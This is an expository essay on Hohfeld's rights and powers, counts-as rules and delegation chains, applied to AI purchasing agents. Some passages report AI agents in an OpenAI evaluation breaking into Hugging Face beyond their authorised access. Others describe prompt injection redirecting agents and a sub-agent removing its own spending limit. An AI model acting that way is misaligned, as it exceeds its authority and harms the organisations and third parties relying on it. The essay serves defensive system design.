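Having a power is also different from having the privilege of using it. A landowner who has promised a neighbour not to sell to a certain buyer can still transfer the land to that buyer, though doing so breaks his promise. The company can restrict its finance officer in two ways. If it forbids her to approve orders from firms in which she owns shares, her approval still takes effect, but the company may discipline her. If it removes her power to approve those orders, her approval has no effect.

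The logician David Makinson, in *On the formal representation of rights relations*, stated this contrast in terms of consequences. As Markovich reports it, a person who acts without permission must expect a sanction, whereas a person who acts without power does not perform the act at all. Markovich gives the example of a signed and witnessed document in which she purports to transfer Trump Tower to her reader. The wording is correct, but ownership of the building does not change.

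Suppose the purchasing agent bypasses the gateway and orders the 8,000-euro machine on the supplier's website. If the 5,000-euro limit restricts only the agent's permission, the company has bought the machine, owes the money and can suspend the agent. If the limit restricts the agent's power, there is no contract, and the supplier bears the cost of an order it may have had no reason to doubt. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry where suppliers could look up such limits in advance. An entry might state that an agent can commit its company to at most $10,000, and a larger transaction would fail to verify. The supplier still has to check the registry, and the law of agency determines what happens if it does not.

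Losing a legal power does not remove the ability to act. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, model a broker who goes bankrupt and loses the power to sell an owner's goods, but can still hand them to a buyer. A finance officer who changes jobs but keeps her login is in the same position.

### A right to spend and a power to raise the limit

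Access-control systems can store privileges and powers in the same form. In Cedar, "the agent may place orders up to 5,000 euros" and "the agent may write to the policy file" would both be permits. But the second lets the agent rewrite the first, so the agent can remove its own limit. An administrator can look for such combinations by checking whether each permitted action changes a permission, a duty, or a fact that either depends on.

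Forbidding the agent to edit the limit protects the company less than an immunity would. If the agent breaks the ban, its edit still takes effect, and the higher limit stays in force until somebody notices. To create an immunity, the company could keep the limit in a store that accepts changes only from the finance officer's authenticated account. Nothing the agent writes elsewhere would then change its limit of 5,000 euros.

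An immunity holds against particular parties. The limit should be immune to changes by the agent and its sub-agents, but the finance officer must be able to change it. The immunity also has to cover indirect changes, because an agent that could appoint a new finance officer could get the limit changed through that officer.

### How many positions are there?

Hohfeld thought formal definitions of his concepts would always be unsatisfactory, so he relied on examples. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger tried modal logic instead, beginning in 1957. As Lindahl (2006) explains, Kanger combined the operator "it shall be the case that" with "X sees to it that" and varied the position of the negations. For one agent and one state of affairs, this produces four questions: whether the agent may bring the state about, whether it may refrain from doing so, whether it may bring about the opposite, and whether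 it may refrain from that. According to Sergot, six combinations of answers are consistent. For two agents, there are 36 pairs of these combinations, of which 26 are consistent.

In a 1977 book, Lindahl added the question of whether an agent may stay passive, bringing about neither F nor its opposite. Suppose the finance officer may let the 8,000-euro order go out and may also stop it. Kanger's scheme gives her the same position whether or not she may leave the request unanswered. Lindahl's scheme separates the two cases, which matters to a company waiting for a machine. An agent can bring about F, bring about its opposite or stay passive, and the rules must permit at least one of these, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 positions. Two agents have nine combinations of acts, but two of these are impossible because one agent cannot bring about F while the other brings about its opposite. The remaining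 seven give 2⁷ − 1 = 127 joint positions.

Some of these joint positions matter in practice. For example, the company might tell two purchasing agents that one of them must record a shared order. The duty then falls on the pair, not on either agent alone, so if the record is missing, the rule does not show which of them failed.

Sergot's own, finer scheme has 255 positions for two agents and one state of affairs. By his formula, a second state of affairs raises the number to about 18 quintillion. That is too many to choose from, so he wrote a program that narrows the list by asking questions. In his example, a university lets administrators use a car park but has banned one of them. The program settles the positions of two administrators, who have three cars between them, in about two dozen questions. One question is whether an administrator with two cars may park both at once, which the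 original rules do not answer. He notes that the car park could equally be a computer file, and its gatekeeper a program that controls access to the file. For the purchasing agent, similar questioning might reveal that no rule covers whether a sub-agent may cancel the agent's orders.

Sergot doubts that the most detailed versions are usable, and he rejects Hohfeld's hope for a small set of basic relations from which to build all the others. The basic types also depend on the setting, and *Types of Rights in Interacting Two Party Systems* derives a different set for contracts. The theory of Kanger and Lindahl, as Sergot presents it, lacks two things that a permission system needs, a way to identify the party to whom a duty is owed and an account of institutional power. Kanger calls one of his types "power", but he means permission to bring something about.

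### Duties to someone

In deontic logic, the formula Or means that the agent must record an order. A directed duty specifies who may complain if the record is missing or excuse the agent from making it, which the formula leaves out. In the norm language eFLINT, every duty has a holder and a claimant, according to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025).

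Theorists disagree about what makes someone the counterparty. Some say it is the person who can enforce the duty, and others say it is the person who benefits from it. Sergot regards these as two useful notions that sometimes coincide. For example, an outside auditor may benefit from prompt records, while only the finance department can demand them. A system that stored a single name would not show whether that person should receive notice of a breach or has standing to waive it.

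Makinson suggested that x has a duty to y if y has the power to start legal action when x fails to perform. Sergot objects that anyone can start a hopeless lawsuit. Markovich therefore defines a duty by a claim that y would win against the courts:

Duty(x, y, F) ↔ □(¬E(x, F) → Claim(y, j, E(x, CF)))

Here E(x, F) means that x sees to it that F, □ means "it is legally necessary that", j is the judiciary, and CF means that x makes up for the failure of F. So x has a duty to y exactly when any failure by x would give y a claim that the courts make x compensate. The definition also covers cases that public authorities bring without a complaint from y, and claims held by children, who cannot always sue for themselves. In a company, the internal audit department could take the place of the courts. If nobody does, the rule imposes no duty in Markovich's sense.

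Markovich's formula for power has a similar shape. It applies to acts that rules create, such as an approval. The rules that make a login or signature count as an approval need a separate logic. A person has a power over y if performing the act necessarily leaves y with a certain duty, privilege, power or disability. Markovich concedes that this admits "trivial" powers. The formula specifies only y's position after the act, and y may have held that position all along. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, add operators for time, which let them express power as a change in y's position.

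In his 1917 paper, Hohfeld distinguished "paucital" rights, which hold against a few definite people, from "multital" rights, which hold against a large and indefinite class. He treated a multital right as one of many similar claims, each against a different person. The supplier's claim to payment is paucital, while the company's claim that nobody tamper with its ledger is multital. A policy writer can express the ledger claim as one general rule, but a rule about payment has to name the parties.

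### Rights that arise from a breach

When somebody breaks a rule, the other party may gain something as well. Dong, van der Torre and Yu, in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (2025), describe four possibilities with the example of a lease. For a late delivery of chairs, they would be:

- A claim: the supplier automatically owes the company a discount.
- A power: the supplier owes the discount only if the company declares a breach.
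- A privilege: the company may withhold payment until the chairs arrive.
- An immunity: if a port strike caused the delay, the company cannot declare a breach.

Software can work out the discount from the delivery date if the claim is automatic, but somebody has to decide whether to use a power. The company and the supplier may instead agree on a new date, which Dong and colleagues call "revision of duty". Once the system records either a declared breach or a revision, it blocks the other for that delivery. The system also records the provenance of authority by storing whether each claim came from the original contract, an automatic remedy, a declared breach or a revision.

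Dong and colleagues propose that software agents representing the parties choose among declaring, revising and waiting. Each agent adds up numerical weights for the reasons on either side. Justifying weights count towards making an option permissible, and requiring weights count towards making it compulsory. In their example, a municipality is late in paying a contractor for work on a park. Declaring a breach has a justifying weight of 3, which is below the requiring weight of 4 for a 30-day extension, so the extension is compulsory. If declaring had a justifying weight of 4, both options would be permissible. The numbers are illustrative, and Dong and colleagues do not test whether a language model can assign them reliably.

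It also matters who holds the power to revise. If the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent can extend a deadline together, they can keep a late delivery from becoming a breach. A cautious company would let its agent report the delay and propose a new date, but have a person decide whether to agree.

### When the duty-bearer is software

Hohfeld tied powers to control by human beings, but his successors allow other parties. In *Rights to Rights*, Lewis thinks of the two parties as people but adds that they might be government bodies or universities. A company therefore fits the scheme, but software fits only if the law makes it a legal person.

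For dealings with outsiders, a workable answer is to treat the agent as a representative. *Delegation Rights* (2026) does this for agents that operate their users' online accounts, so the account holder remains the party to the contract. By the same reasoning, when the purchasing agent orders chairs, the company, not the agent, gets the claim to delivery and the duty to pay. Markovich notes that civil-law countries separate the capacity to have rights from the capacity to change them, and that children have the first but may lack the second. The agent has the second without the first, since its orders change what the company owes but it has no rights or debts of its own.

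Duties inside the company are harder to classify. The company is the obvious holder of the claim to a ledger entry, but a claim is of little use against a party that cannot compensate for a loss. The finance department could have the agent write a late entry, which would count as compensation in Markovich's broad sense, but the department could not recover a tax penalty from the agent.

Sergot reports a definition by Lindahl that makes x's duty to y depend on whether y "is wronged" if x fails to perform. With a few further assumptions, the definition implies that if x has a duty to y to bring something about, y has a duty to x not to prevent it. So if the agent has a duty to the company to record an order, the company would have a duty to the agent not to freeze the ledger. This is strange, because it is hard to see how a freeze could wrong a purchasing program.

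Both difficulties ease if the duty belongs to the procurement team that runs the agent. The finance department then has its claim against people who can correct the record and pay the penalty from their budget. If the rulebook names only the agent, finance has nobody to demand the money from. The duty not to obstruct also makes sense, because finance should not blame the team for a missing entry when finance has frozen the ledger. The instruction to record each order stays in the agent's software as the team's way of performing its duty.

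## When does an agent's act count as an exercise of authority?

An agent's act counts as an exercise of authority when the organisation's rules give it that status. The finance officer approves the 8,000-euro order by logging in and clicking a button. A program with her password could produce the same database entry. Hohfeld's scheme describes how her approval changes the agent's permission to place the order, but it does not explain how a click can be an approval.

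### Rules that create what they govern

In *Constitutive Rules*, the philosopher John Searle distinguishes regulative rules, which govern behaviour that exists without them, from constitutive rules, which make new forms of behaviour possible. The duty to record each order within a day is regulative, since people could write orders in a ledger before anyone required them to. The rule that a finance officer's entry in the approval system counts as approval is constitutive, because without some rule of that kind the entry would not be an approval.

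Searle gave constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C", which is why they are also called counts-as rules. X is often a brute fact, which can exist without any institution, while Y is an institutional fact and depends on one. Grossi and Jones, in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, give the example of chess, where a certain arrangement of pieces counts as checkmate. They also quote John Rawls's point that a person alone in a field can run or swing a bat, but nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball.

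Institutional facts also reduce the number of rules an institution has to write and change. Alf Ross, who devised the puzzle about the letter, imagined a tribe whose members become "tû-tû" if they eat the chief's food or break certain other taboos. Anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. Ross argued that legal terms such as "ownership" also link a set of facts to a set of consequences. Suppose the company accepts an officer's click, a deputy's signed form or a board resolution as approval. Each has four consequences: the order may go out, the budget shrinks, the ledger entry needs an approval number and the auditor receives a copy. Linking each kind of approval directly to each consequence takes 3 × 4 = 12 rules. If the rules use the term "approved", the company needs only 3 + 4 = 7, three for what counts as approved and four for what follows. If it stops accepting the deputy's form,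 it deletes one rule instead of four.

### A logic of institutional power

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot began the formal study of counts-as rules in 1996. They write A ⇒c B for "A counts as B in institution c". As Grossi and Jones set it out, the logic lets logically equivalent statements replace one another on either side of the arrow, and it has three further principles:

- If A counts as B and A counts as C, then A counts as B ∧ C.
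- If A counts as C and B counts as C, then A ∨ B counts as C.
- If A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C. Logicians dispute this principle more than the others, and some later systems replace it with a weaker one.

A second operator, Dc, means roughly "it holds in institution c that". It obeys the same K and D axioms as obligation does in standard deontic logic. Two formulas connect it to the arrow:

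- (A ⇒c B) → Dc(A → B). A counts-as rule is one of the institution's constraints.
- (A ⇒c B) → (A → Dc A). If A appears on the left of a counts-as rule and A happens, the institution recognises that it has happened.

Let s be "the finance officer confirms the order in the approval system", a "the order is approved" and g "the agent is permitted to place the order":

1. s ⇒c a (a company rule)
2. a ⇒c g (a company rule)
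3. s (she confirms the order)
4. Dc(s → a) (from 1)
5. Dc s (from 1 and 3)
6. Dc a (from 4 and 5, by K)
7. Dc(a → g) (from 2)
8. Dc g (from 6 and 7, by K)

In this way a physical act changes a permission. The systems of deontic logic described earlier could not express such a change. The conclusion holds only within the company. The same click may not count as an approval at the company's bank, which has its own rules about who can approve a payment.

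This logic leaves out two inferences that ordinary logic allows. First, if s counts as approval, it does not follow that s counts as "approval or a transfer of the company's cash". In deontic logic, that kind of weakening led to Ross's paradox. Second, one cannot freely add conditions to the left side of the arrow. Jones and Sergot justify this with an official who can marry couples by performing a ritual. Suppose a woman induces him to perform it. "She induces him to perform the ritual" entails "he performs the ritual", so if conditions could be added freely, her act would also count as marrying the couple. But she has no power to marry anyone. Likewise, a purchasing agent that persuades the officer to approve an order still has no power to approve it.

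The approval is valid even if the agent misled the officer, because the derivation depends only on the fact that she confirmed the order. A company that wants a different result needs rules with exceptions. Grossi and Jones describe a system by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo in which an official's declaration normally marries a couple, but a higher-priority rule blocks that effect if the couple threatened to kill the official. The company could similarly give priority to a rule that an approval has no effect if the request misstated the price.

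### Power without permission, and permission without power

A counts-as rule specifies what follows if somebody performs an act, but not whether they are permitted or able to perform it. Power therefore implies neither permission nor ability.

*Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* (Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, 2023) takes an example of power without permission from canon law. Priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers but may no longer use them. If a former priest performs a sacrament, he breaks a rule, but the sacrament still takes effect. The paper's example of permission without power is smoking, which people may do in some places without anyone having to confer a power on them. Similarly, a purchasing agent may have permission to write "looks fine to me" beside a pending order, but its comment does not approve the order.

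An agent can also have a power without being able to exercise it. A finance officer on a flight without internet still has the power to approve orders, but she cannot use it until she lands. Conversely, an agent that has obtained her password can enter an approval, but whether the entry counts depends on the wording of the rule. If the rule requires an entry *by the officer*, the agent's entry is void, although the software cannot distinguish it from hers. If an entry *from the officer's account* is enough, the company has given the power to approve to anybody who can log in as her. Organisations sometimes do this on purpose. Sileno and colleagues mention a department in which a secretary's signature counts as the employer's.

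The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described legal powers by who qualifies to hold them, how the holder must exercise them, and which rights and duties they can change. At the company, finance officers might hold the power to approve orders above 5,000 euros, up to some ceiling, and exercise it by confirming in the approval system. A gateway can read the method and the amount from the approval record, but it needs an up-to-date register of finance officers to check that the approver is one.

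Computer systems generally treat permission and power as the same thing, according to Sileno and colleagues. In a database, a user who lacks a privilege cannot perform the operation. On a large scale, however, users may have the power to do what they are not permitted to do. A digital marketplace may check every transaction in advance, but its infrastructure can still let traders combine transactions into a prohibited fraud that nobody recognises until later.

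### Who may change the rules?

The finance officer's power comes from a rule, and someone needed the power to make that rule. *Governing Governance* (King 2016) represents such powers as counts-as rules that modify other rules. For example, a government's vote counts as changing the law. In the company, a decision by the finance director might count as raising the agent's limit. If an engineer changes the number in the policy file without such a decision, the gateway enforces the new number, but the agent's limit under the company's rules is still 5,000 euros.

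King separates what rule-makers *should* do from what they *can* do. A government should respect human-rights treaties and may face punishment for passing a law that violates them. But it can pass a law only through its own legislative procedure, and if it skips that procedure, the result is not a law. Makinson drew the same contrast between acting without permission and acting without power. The contrast also applies to a department that writes rules for the company's agents.

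Validity is harder to determine when a change applies to the past. In an example by King, Dignum and Jonker, a monarch enacts a law that all fences must be white, and parliament then retroactively repeals the monarch's power to make laws. This also invalidates the fence law. Suppose the company decides in April that a manager's power to raise limits ended on 1 March. An increase she made on 5 March is then invalid, and the agent no longer has authority for any order above the old limit that it has placed since. King and colleagues also note that the European Convention on Human Rights rules out retroactive criminalisation, so the validity of a change can depend on its effects. A company could similarly rule that no change may withdraw authority from an order the agent has already placed. Either way, it needs a dated record of each change and who made it, which the current policy file alone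 doesn't contain.

Each power to change rules comes from a further rule, and this chain has to end somewhere. Within a company, it may end with the articles of association and company law. Grossi and Jones describe a more general answer from Emiliano Lorini and colleagues. In their logic, a counts-as rule holds only if the members of the institution accept it. On that view, if engineers put a rule into the policy file but the rest of the company never accepted it, it is not a company rule, however reliably the gateway enforces it.

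### A model with two layers

Counts-as rules do not show which acts can happen, or in what order. In October 2026, Marino and colleagues published a model that represents this separately from the rules. Its first layer is a Petri net, a standard diagram for processes. Circles called places hold tokens, which stand for resources or conditions, such as goods in stock. An action is possible when every place it draws on holds enough tokens. When the action occurs, it removes those tokens and puts others in the places it leads to. The model assigns each action to the actors that can perform it. An actor has the *ability* to perform an action if the action is assigned to it and currently possible. An action is *realisable* if it is possible now or in some situation that can still arise.

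The second layer is a set I of the powers and duties that actors hold at a given moment. Rules of the form "when action t occurs, add (or remove) this power or duty" update it:

I′ = (I \ Deact(t)) ∪ Act(t),

where Deact(t) contains what the action removes and Act(t) what it adds. Marino and colleagues then define two properties that a well-designed system should have in every situation it can reach:

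- *Groundedness*: every current power or duty covers at least one action that is assigned to its holder and still realisable.
- *Legitimacy*: if an actor is able to perform an action now, it holds a current power that covers the action.

The example is a consignment, in which an owner leaves goods with a broker who has the power to sell them. The owner can end the arrangement at any time. Once the owner instructs the broker to sell, the broker also has a duty to sell. A sale is then possible as long as the goods are there and the mandate is open. A creditor of the broker can have him declared bankrupt, which ends his power to sell and gives the creditor a power to seize the goods. The table shows the broker's position if one of these events follows the instruction.

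| Event | Can he still sell? | Power to sell | Duty to sell | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | No, the goods are gone | Remains | Ends | A power he can no longer use |
| Bankruptcy | Yes | Ends | Remains | An ability without a power |
| Bankruptcy, then seizure | No, the goods are gone | Ended at bankruptcy | Remains | A duty he can no longer perform |

The first and third defects violate groundedness, and the second violates legitimacy. Bankruptcy leaves the ability in place because it does not remove the goods or close the mandate in the process layer. The defects come from the design and the order of events rather than from anyone's misbehavior, so an analyst can find them before the system runs.

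If the bankrupt broker sells the goods anyway, the model ends his duty to sell just as it would after a valid sale, because its rules apply to an action whether or not the actor had the power to perform it. Marino and colleagues leave open whether such a sale has its intended effect of making the buyer the owner. The same gap would exist if a purchasing agent placed an order after losing its authority, which is when the company and the supplier most need to know whether they have a contract.

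The model also contains no permissions or prohibitions. A former priest who can still perform a sacrament would pass the legitimacy test because his power covers the act, while smoking would fail because no power covers it. A company using the model would therefore have to limit it to acts with institutional effects, such as ordering and approving, or add permissions as a third kind of position. The definitions do not directly compare duties with powers either, although after the bankruptcy the broker has a duty to sell goods he has no power to sell.

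### Why changing the rules leaves abilities in place

Marino and colleagues prove that no change to the rules of their model can remove an ability. Any sequence of actions that can happen with the rules can also happen without them, since the rules add no actions. Conversely, any sequence that the process allows can also happen with the rules, because the powers and duties can be calculated after each step and no rule blocks the next one. The same situations can therefore arise under any set of rules. Since an actor's abilities depend only on the situation and on the actions assigned to that actor, they are also the same under any set of rules.

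This follows almost directly from the decision to let rules record actions but not stop them. It mainly helps a designer work out where to repair a defect. Groundedness and legitimacy are if-then statements, so the designer can correct a violation by making the "if" part false or the "then" part true.

| Defect | Repair by reduction | Repair by expansion |
|---|---|---|
| An ability without a power | Remove the ability, in the process | Grant the power, in the rules |
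| A power or duty that its holder cannot carry out | Withdraw it, in the rules | Make the action possible, in the process |

Marino and colleagues accept only repairs that reduce abilities, powers or duties, unless there is an independent reason to expand them. Without this restriction, a designer who discovered that a bankrupt broker could still sell might respond by authorising the sale. The restriction means that designers have to fix excess abilities by changing the process, and stale powers or duties by changing the rules.

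Removing every ability would also remove the excess ones, so the designer lists outcomes that must remain possible. In the example, these are a sale, a termination by the owner and a seizure. In the repaired version, a sale also ends the broker's power to sell, and a bankruptcy also closes the mandate, so no sale can follow it. Whichever of sale, termination and bankruptcy comes first also cancels the duty to sell. Marino and colleagues worked out this repair by hand. They tried the model only on this stylised case, loosely inspired by a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection, and left efficient methods for checking larger systems to future work.

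### Revoking an agent's authority

Suppose the company ends the purchasing agent's role by deleting the agent from a register of who may buy. The agent no longer has the power to order, but it still has the ability, because the supplier accepts its credential. Further edits to the register won't remove that ability. Someone has to cancel the credential or ask the supplier to close the account.

Cancelling everything at once can create the opposite defect. If the agent placed an order on Monday morning, it still has a duty to record the order but can no longer write in the ledger. The company could cancel the duty (reduction), which would leave a gap in its books, or restore the access right it has just withdrawn (expansion). The company can avoid both by cancelling the ordering credential first and the ledger credential after the last entry, or by passing the duty to a member of staff.

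A blocking policy engine belongs to the process layer, even though people write its contents as rules. The gateway adds a condition to the action, so an order goes out only if the engine returns "allow", just as a sale can happen only if there are goods. Computer scientists use the term regimentation for making a forbidden action impossible instead of detecting and penalising it. If the engine checks the register at every call, deleting the role removes the agent's ability to order through the gateway. If the engine stores its answers for ten minutes, the agent may keep that ability for up to ten minutes after losing the power. An order through the supplier's website is a separate action in the model, and the register has no effect on it unless somebody builds a similar check there.

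Engineers who decide which credentials an agent holds and which routes pass through the gateway are therefore making institutional decisions as well as technical ones. Boer and Sileno argue in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that when a distributed AI system acts in socially consequential settings, its architecture performs an institutional function by allocating practical powers and duties. A finance director may believe that she controls who can spend the company's money, even though an engineer's network settings have given that ability to an agent she has never authorised.

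### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marino and colleagues cite the incident as an example of agents that have authority to use tools for a task but gain access beyond what their designers intended. The agents' authority covered an evaluation, and Hugging Face had not given them access to the systems they entered, so in the model's terms they had the ability to enter those systems but no power to do so.

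The agents' actions did not show whom they were acting for. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, when Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind the attack. Hugging Face could contain the intrusion without knowing this, but it could not tell whether the attack came from a criminal or another company's experiment.

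Several of the measures in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* fit the principle that excess abilities should be fixed by changing the process, including protections on network access across its research systems and confinement of the environments where agents run code. Stricter written instructions about the purpose of an evaluation would not have changed what the agents could reach. OpenAI also plans better monitoring and further alignment training. Monitoring limits an ability only if an alert leads a person or program to stop the action. Training may make an agent less likely to use an ability it should not have, but does not remove it. The report states that safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which suggests that the research environment lacked a check the company already had.

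An analysis of the kind Marino and colleagues propose probably would not have found the problem in advance, because the method examines only actions that somebody has put into the diagram. An analyst who drew the diagram from the evaluation's intended design would have left out any route that the designers had not foreseen, and the resulting model would have satisfied the legitimacy test. The analyst would first need to find out what the agents could reach in the running system. The regular automated security tests that OpenAI plans could identify some of the missing actions.

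## How can authority pass along a chain of agents without growing?

Authority does not grow along a chain if each agent can pass on only what it holds, and if all agents drawing on one grant share a single limit on total use. Access-control research has a precise rule for passing authority on, but a shared limit needs a running count, which no individual permission contains. The company faces both problems as soon as its purchasing agent gives part of a job to a sub-agent, because suppliers then receive orders from a program that nobody at the company has directly authorised.

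### Speaking for someone else

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, worked out how a computer can conclude that one party is making a request on another's behalf. In their notation, "A says s" means that party A has made the statement s, and a request is a statement too, such as "this order goes out". "A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B also says. An entry on an access list becomes "A controls s", which is short for "if A says s, then s". Two rules do most of the work:

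- Speaking for: if A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s.
- Hand-off: if B says that A speaks for B, then A speaks for B.

Suppose a supplier's access list has an entry for the company but none for its agents. Let o be "the order for chairs goes out":

1. The company says that the purchasing agent speaks for the company. (a signed certificate)
2. The purchasing agent speaks for the company. (from 1, by hand-off)
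3. The purchasing agent says that the sub-agent speaks for the purchasing agent. (a second certificate)
4. The sub-agent speaks for the purchasing agent. (from 3, by hand-off)
5. The sub-agent says o. (the request)
6. The purchasing agent says o. (from 4 and 5)
7. The company says o. (from 2 and 6)
8. The company controls o. (the supplier's access list)
9. The order goes out. (from 7 and 8)

The supplier can accept the order without having heard of either agent. But the rule for speaking applies to every statement, so if the purchasing agent says "our limit is now 50,000 euros", the company says so too. The purchasing agent can also say that the sub-agent speaks for *the company*, and by the same two rules the sub-agent then does so directly. If the company later withdraws the purchasing agent's certificate, a server that has stored this conclusion will keep accepting the sub-agent's orders.

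The agents' names also disappear at line 7. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, calls this kind of sharing impersonation and compares it to telling a friend your secret code for a night club. The club cannot tell which of you came in, and you cannot shut your friend out without changing your own code. In a delegation, by contrast, you can revoke the delegate's permission separately and trace its use to the delegate.

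One remedy is to restrict "speaks for" to a set of statements, such as orders for chairs below a certain price. Another is to name both the agent and the company in the request. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) allows compound parties that express delegated authority, such as "the purchasing agent for the company". The supplier can give that compound party fewer rights on its access list than the company has.

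### Can anyone tell in advance whether a right will leak?

Before the agents start work, an administrator may want to know whether any series of permitted steps could give a sub-agent a right it should never have. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The paper represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check whether certain rights are present and then add or remove rights, rows or columns. Commands can be written so that the table simulates any computer program and gives out the forbidden right exactly when that program halts. An algorithm that answered the administrator's question for every system could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

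The proof relies on commands that can add rows without limit, and an agent that starts sub-agents whenever it needs them does much the same. But the result concerns all possible systems taken together, and many particular kinds are easy to check. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year that can be checked in time proportional to its size. The question is also decidable when each command makes a single change to the table. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected an error in the original proof of how hard that case is.

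Ravi Sandhu showed in 1988 that systems with certain restrictions on creation form another decidable class. In these systems, a program may create others of its own type only if they start with no more authority than it has, and different types may not create one another in a cycle. The company could adopt a stricter version in which its purchasing agent can create searching and ordering sub-agents, but they cannot create anything. An administrator could then list every right that each type of agent might obtain.

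### Narrowing the grant at every link

Under the rule of attenuation, a delegate may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. A grant can be written as (R, d, t, C), where R is the set of permitted requests, d the number of further times the authority may be passed on, t the expiry time and C the conditions of use. Its holder may issue a new grant (R′, d′, t′, C′) only if d is at least 1 and

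R′ ⊆ R, d′ ≤ d − 1, t′ ≤ t, and C′ implies C.

| | Company to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Orders up to 5,000 euros from approved suppliers | Orders for chairs up to 3,000 euros from supplier A, which is approved |
| Further links | 1 | 0 |
| Expiry | 31 December | Friday of this week |
| Conditions | Through the gateway | Through the gateway, in office hours |

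The gateway can avoid relying on the purchasing agent to follow the rule by accepting a request only if every grant in the chain permits it. The effective authority is then the intersection R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ. If the purchasing agent mistakenly writes 8,000 euros into the sub-agent's grant, the sub-agent still cannot order for more than 5,000.

Limits stated as numbers or dates are easy to compare, but others are not. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, note that attenuation needs an ordering of scopes, which differs between fields. For example, "any furniture up to 3,000 euros" is neither wider nor narrower than "anything from supplier A up to 5,000 euros". Limits written in ordinary language are even harder to compare. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, note that the meaning of "sensitive data" varies with context, and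 they recommend using structured rules to restrict access to listed resources instead.

The depth limit is more controversial. Bucci and colleagues argue that banning delegation makes systems less secure. In one of their cases, Bob may query and update a resource but may not delegate. He wants to run a program that needs only the query permission. Since he cannot delegate that permission, he gives the program his own login secret. The program can now do everything Bob can, and its actions are logged as his. An agent whose secrets are kept in a gateway cannot share them, but it can still place any order a sub-agent asks for. A depth limit therefore works best on sub-agents with small, self-contained jobs, because they have little reason to get around it.

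### The confused deputy

An agent with properly limited authority can still use it for the wrong party. In the classic case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, the agent is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable file. In the version by Bucci and colleagues, the compiler runs with Bob's permissions, which include writing to a log of billing records. Alice may only read that log. She asks the compiler to translate her program and names the log as the output file. The compiler has permission to write there, so it overwrites the billing records. It is called a "confused deputy" because it uses Bob's authority on a file that Alice chose.

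The same thing can happen in purchasing. Suppose the purchasing agent can charge orders to any department's budget, and a sub-agent working for marketing asks it to order chairs and charge them to engineering. A gateway that checks only the purchasing agent's credential will let the order through.

A capability prevents this by combining the name of a resource with the permission to use it in one unforgeable token. Alice would have to give the compiler a capability to write to whichever output file she chose, and she has none for the log. The marketing sub-agent would likewise have to supply a capability for the engineering budget. The protection weakens if one capability covers many resources, because the requester again has to name the target separately. Bucci and colleagues recommend that the holder of a broad grant first issue itself a narrow one that covers only the resource it wants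 to use.

Language models create two further difficulties. First, capabilities depend on secrets, and a cleverly worded request may lead an agent to reveal one. Alan Karp, the draft's editor, suggests having a conventional program hold the secrets and use them at the agent's request. Second, text can confuse the deputy without changing its permissions. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes cases in which a crafted input redirects an agent while every access check passes.

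Dividing authority among agents limits the damage a malicious instruction can do, but may not prevent it. In an example by Ibrahim and Li, a design document contains an instruction to publish the contents of a code repository. The agent that reads the document cannot comply because it has no access to the repository, but a planning agent above it can grant that access to a coding agent. If the first agent passes the instruction to the planner in its summary and the planner acts on it, the planner may issue a valid grant, and the check will then allow the publication.

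### Two sub-agents and one budget

Suppose the company wants to furnish an office for at most 5,000 euros. The purchasing agent splits the job between two sub-agents and gives each a limit of 5,000 euros per order. Both grants satisfy the rule of attenuation, since neither sub-agent may place an order that the purchasing agent could not. One buys desks for 4,000 euros and the other buys chairs for 4,000, so the company spends 8,000. Narrowing each grant to 3,000 euros per order would still allow two orders totalling 6,000, and each sub-agent could order more than once.

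Limiting each sub-agent's total spending does not solve the problem either. If the two sub-agents spend x₁ and x₂ in total, the grants ensure that x₁ ≤ 5,000 and x₂ ≤ 5,000, but the company needs x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5,000. Set inclusion does not limit this sum because it compares a delegate's authority only with that of the party above it, and the sum also depends on what the other delegates have spent.

The purchasing agent could split the budget and let each sub-agent spend up to 2,500 euros in total. This keeps spending within the budget even if the sub-agents never communicate, but it blocks desks for 3,000 euros even when the chairs cost only 1,000. With a shared budget, either sub-agent can spend what the other leaves, provided both use the same ledger.

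A shared ledger can still fail if checking the balance and spending the money are separate steps, because both sub-agents might see enough money for their orders before either one spends it. Database engineers prevent this with an atomic reservation, which checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible step. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for $4,000 that arrive together when $5,000 of an agent's monthly limit remains. The ledger handles them one at a time, so the first reservation succeeds and the other request fails for lack of capacity. It confirms a reservation when the payment goes ahead and releases it if the order expires or someone cancels it. The money is unavailable in the meantime, so an order that waits two days for a finance officer can hold up other purchases.

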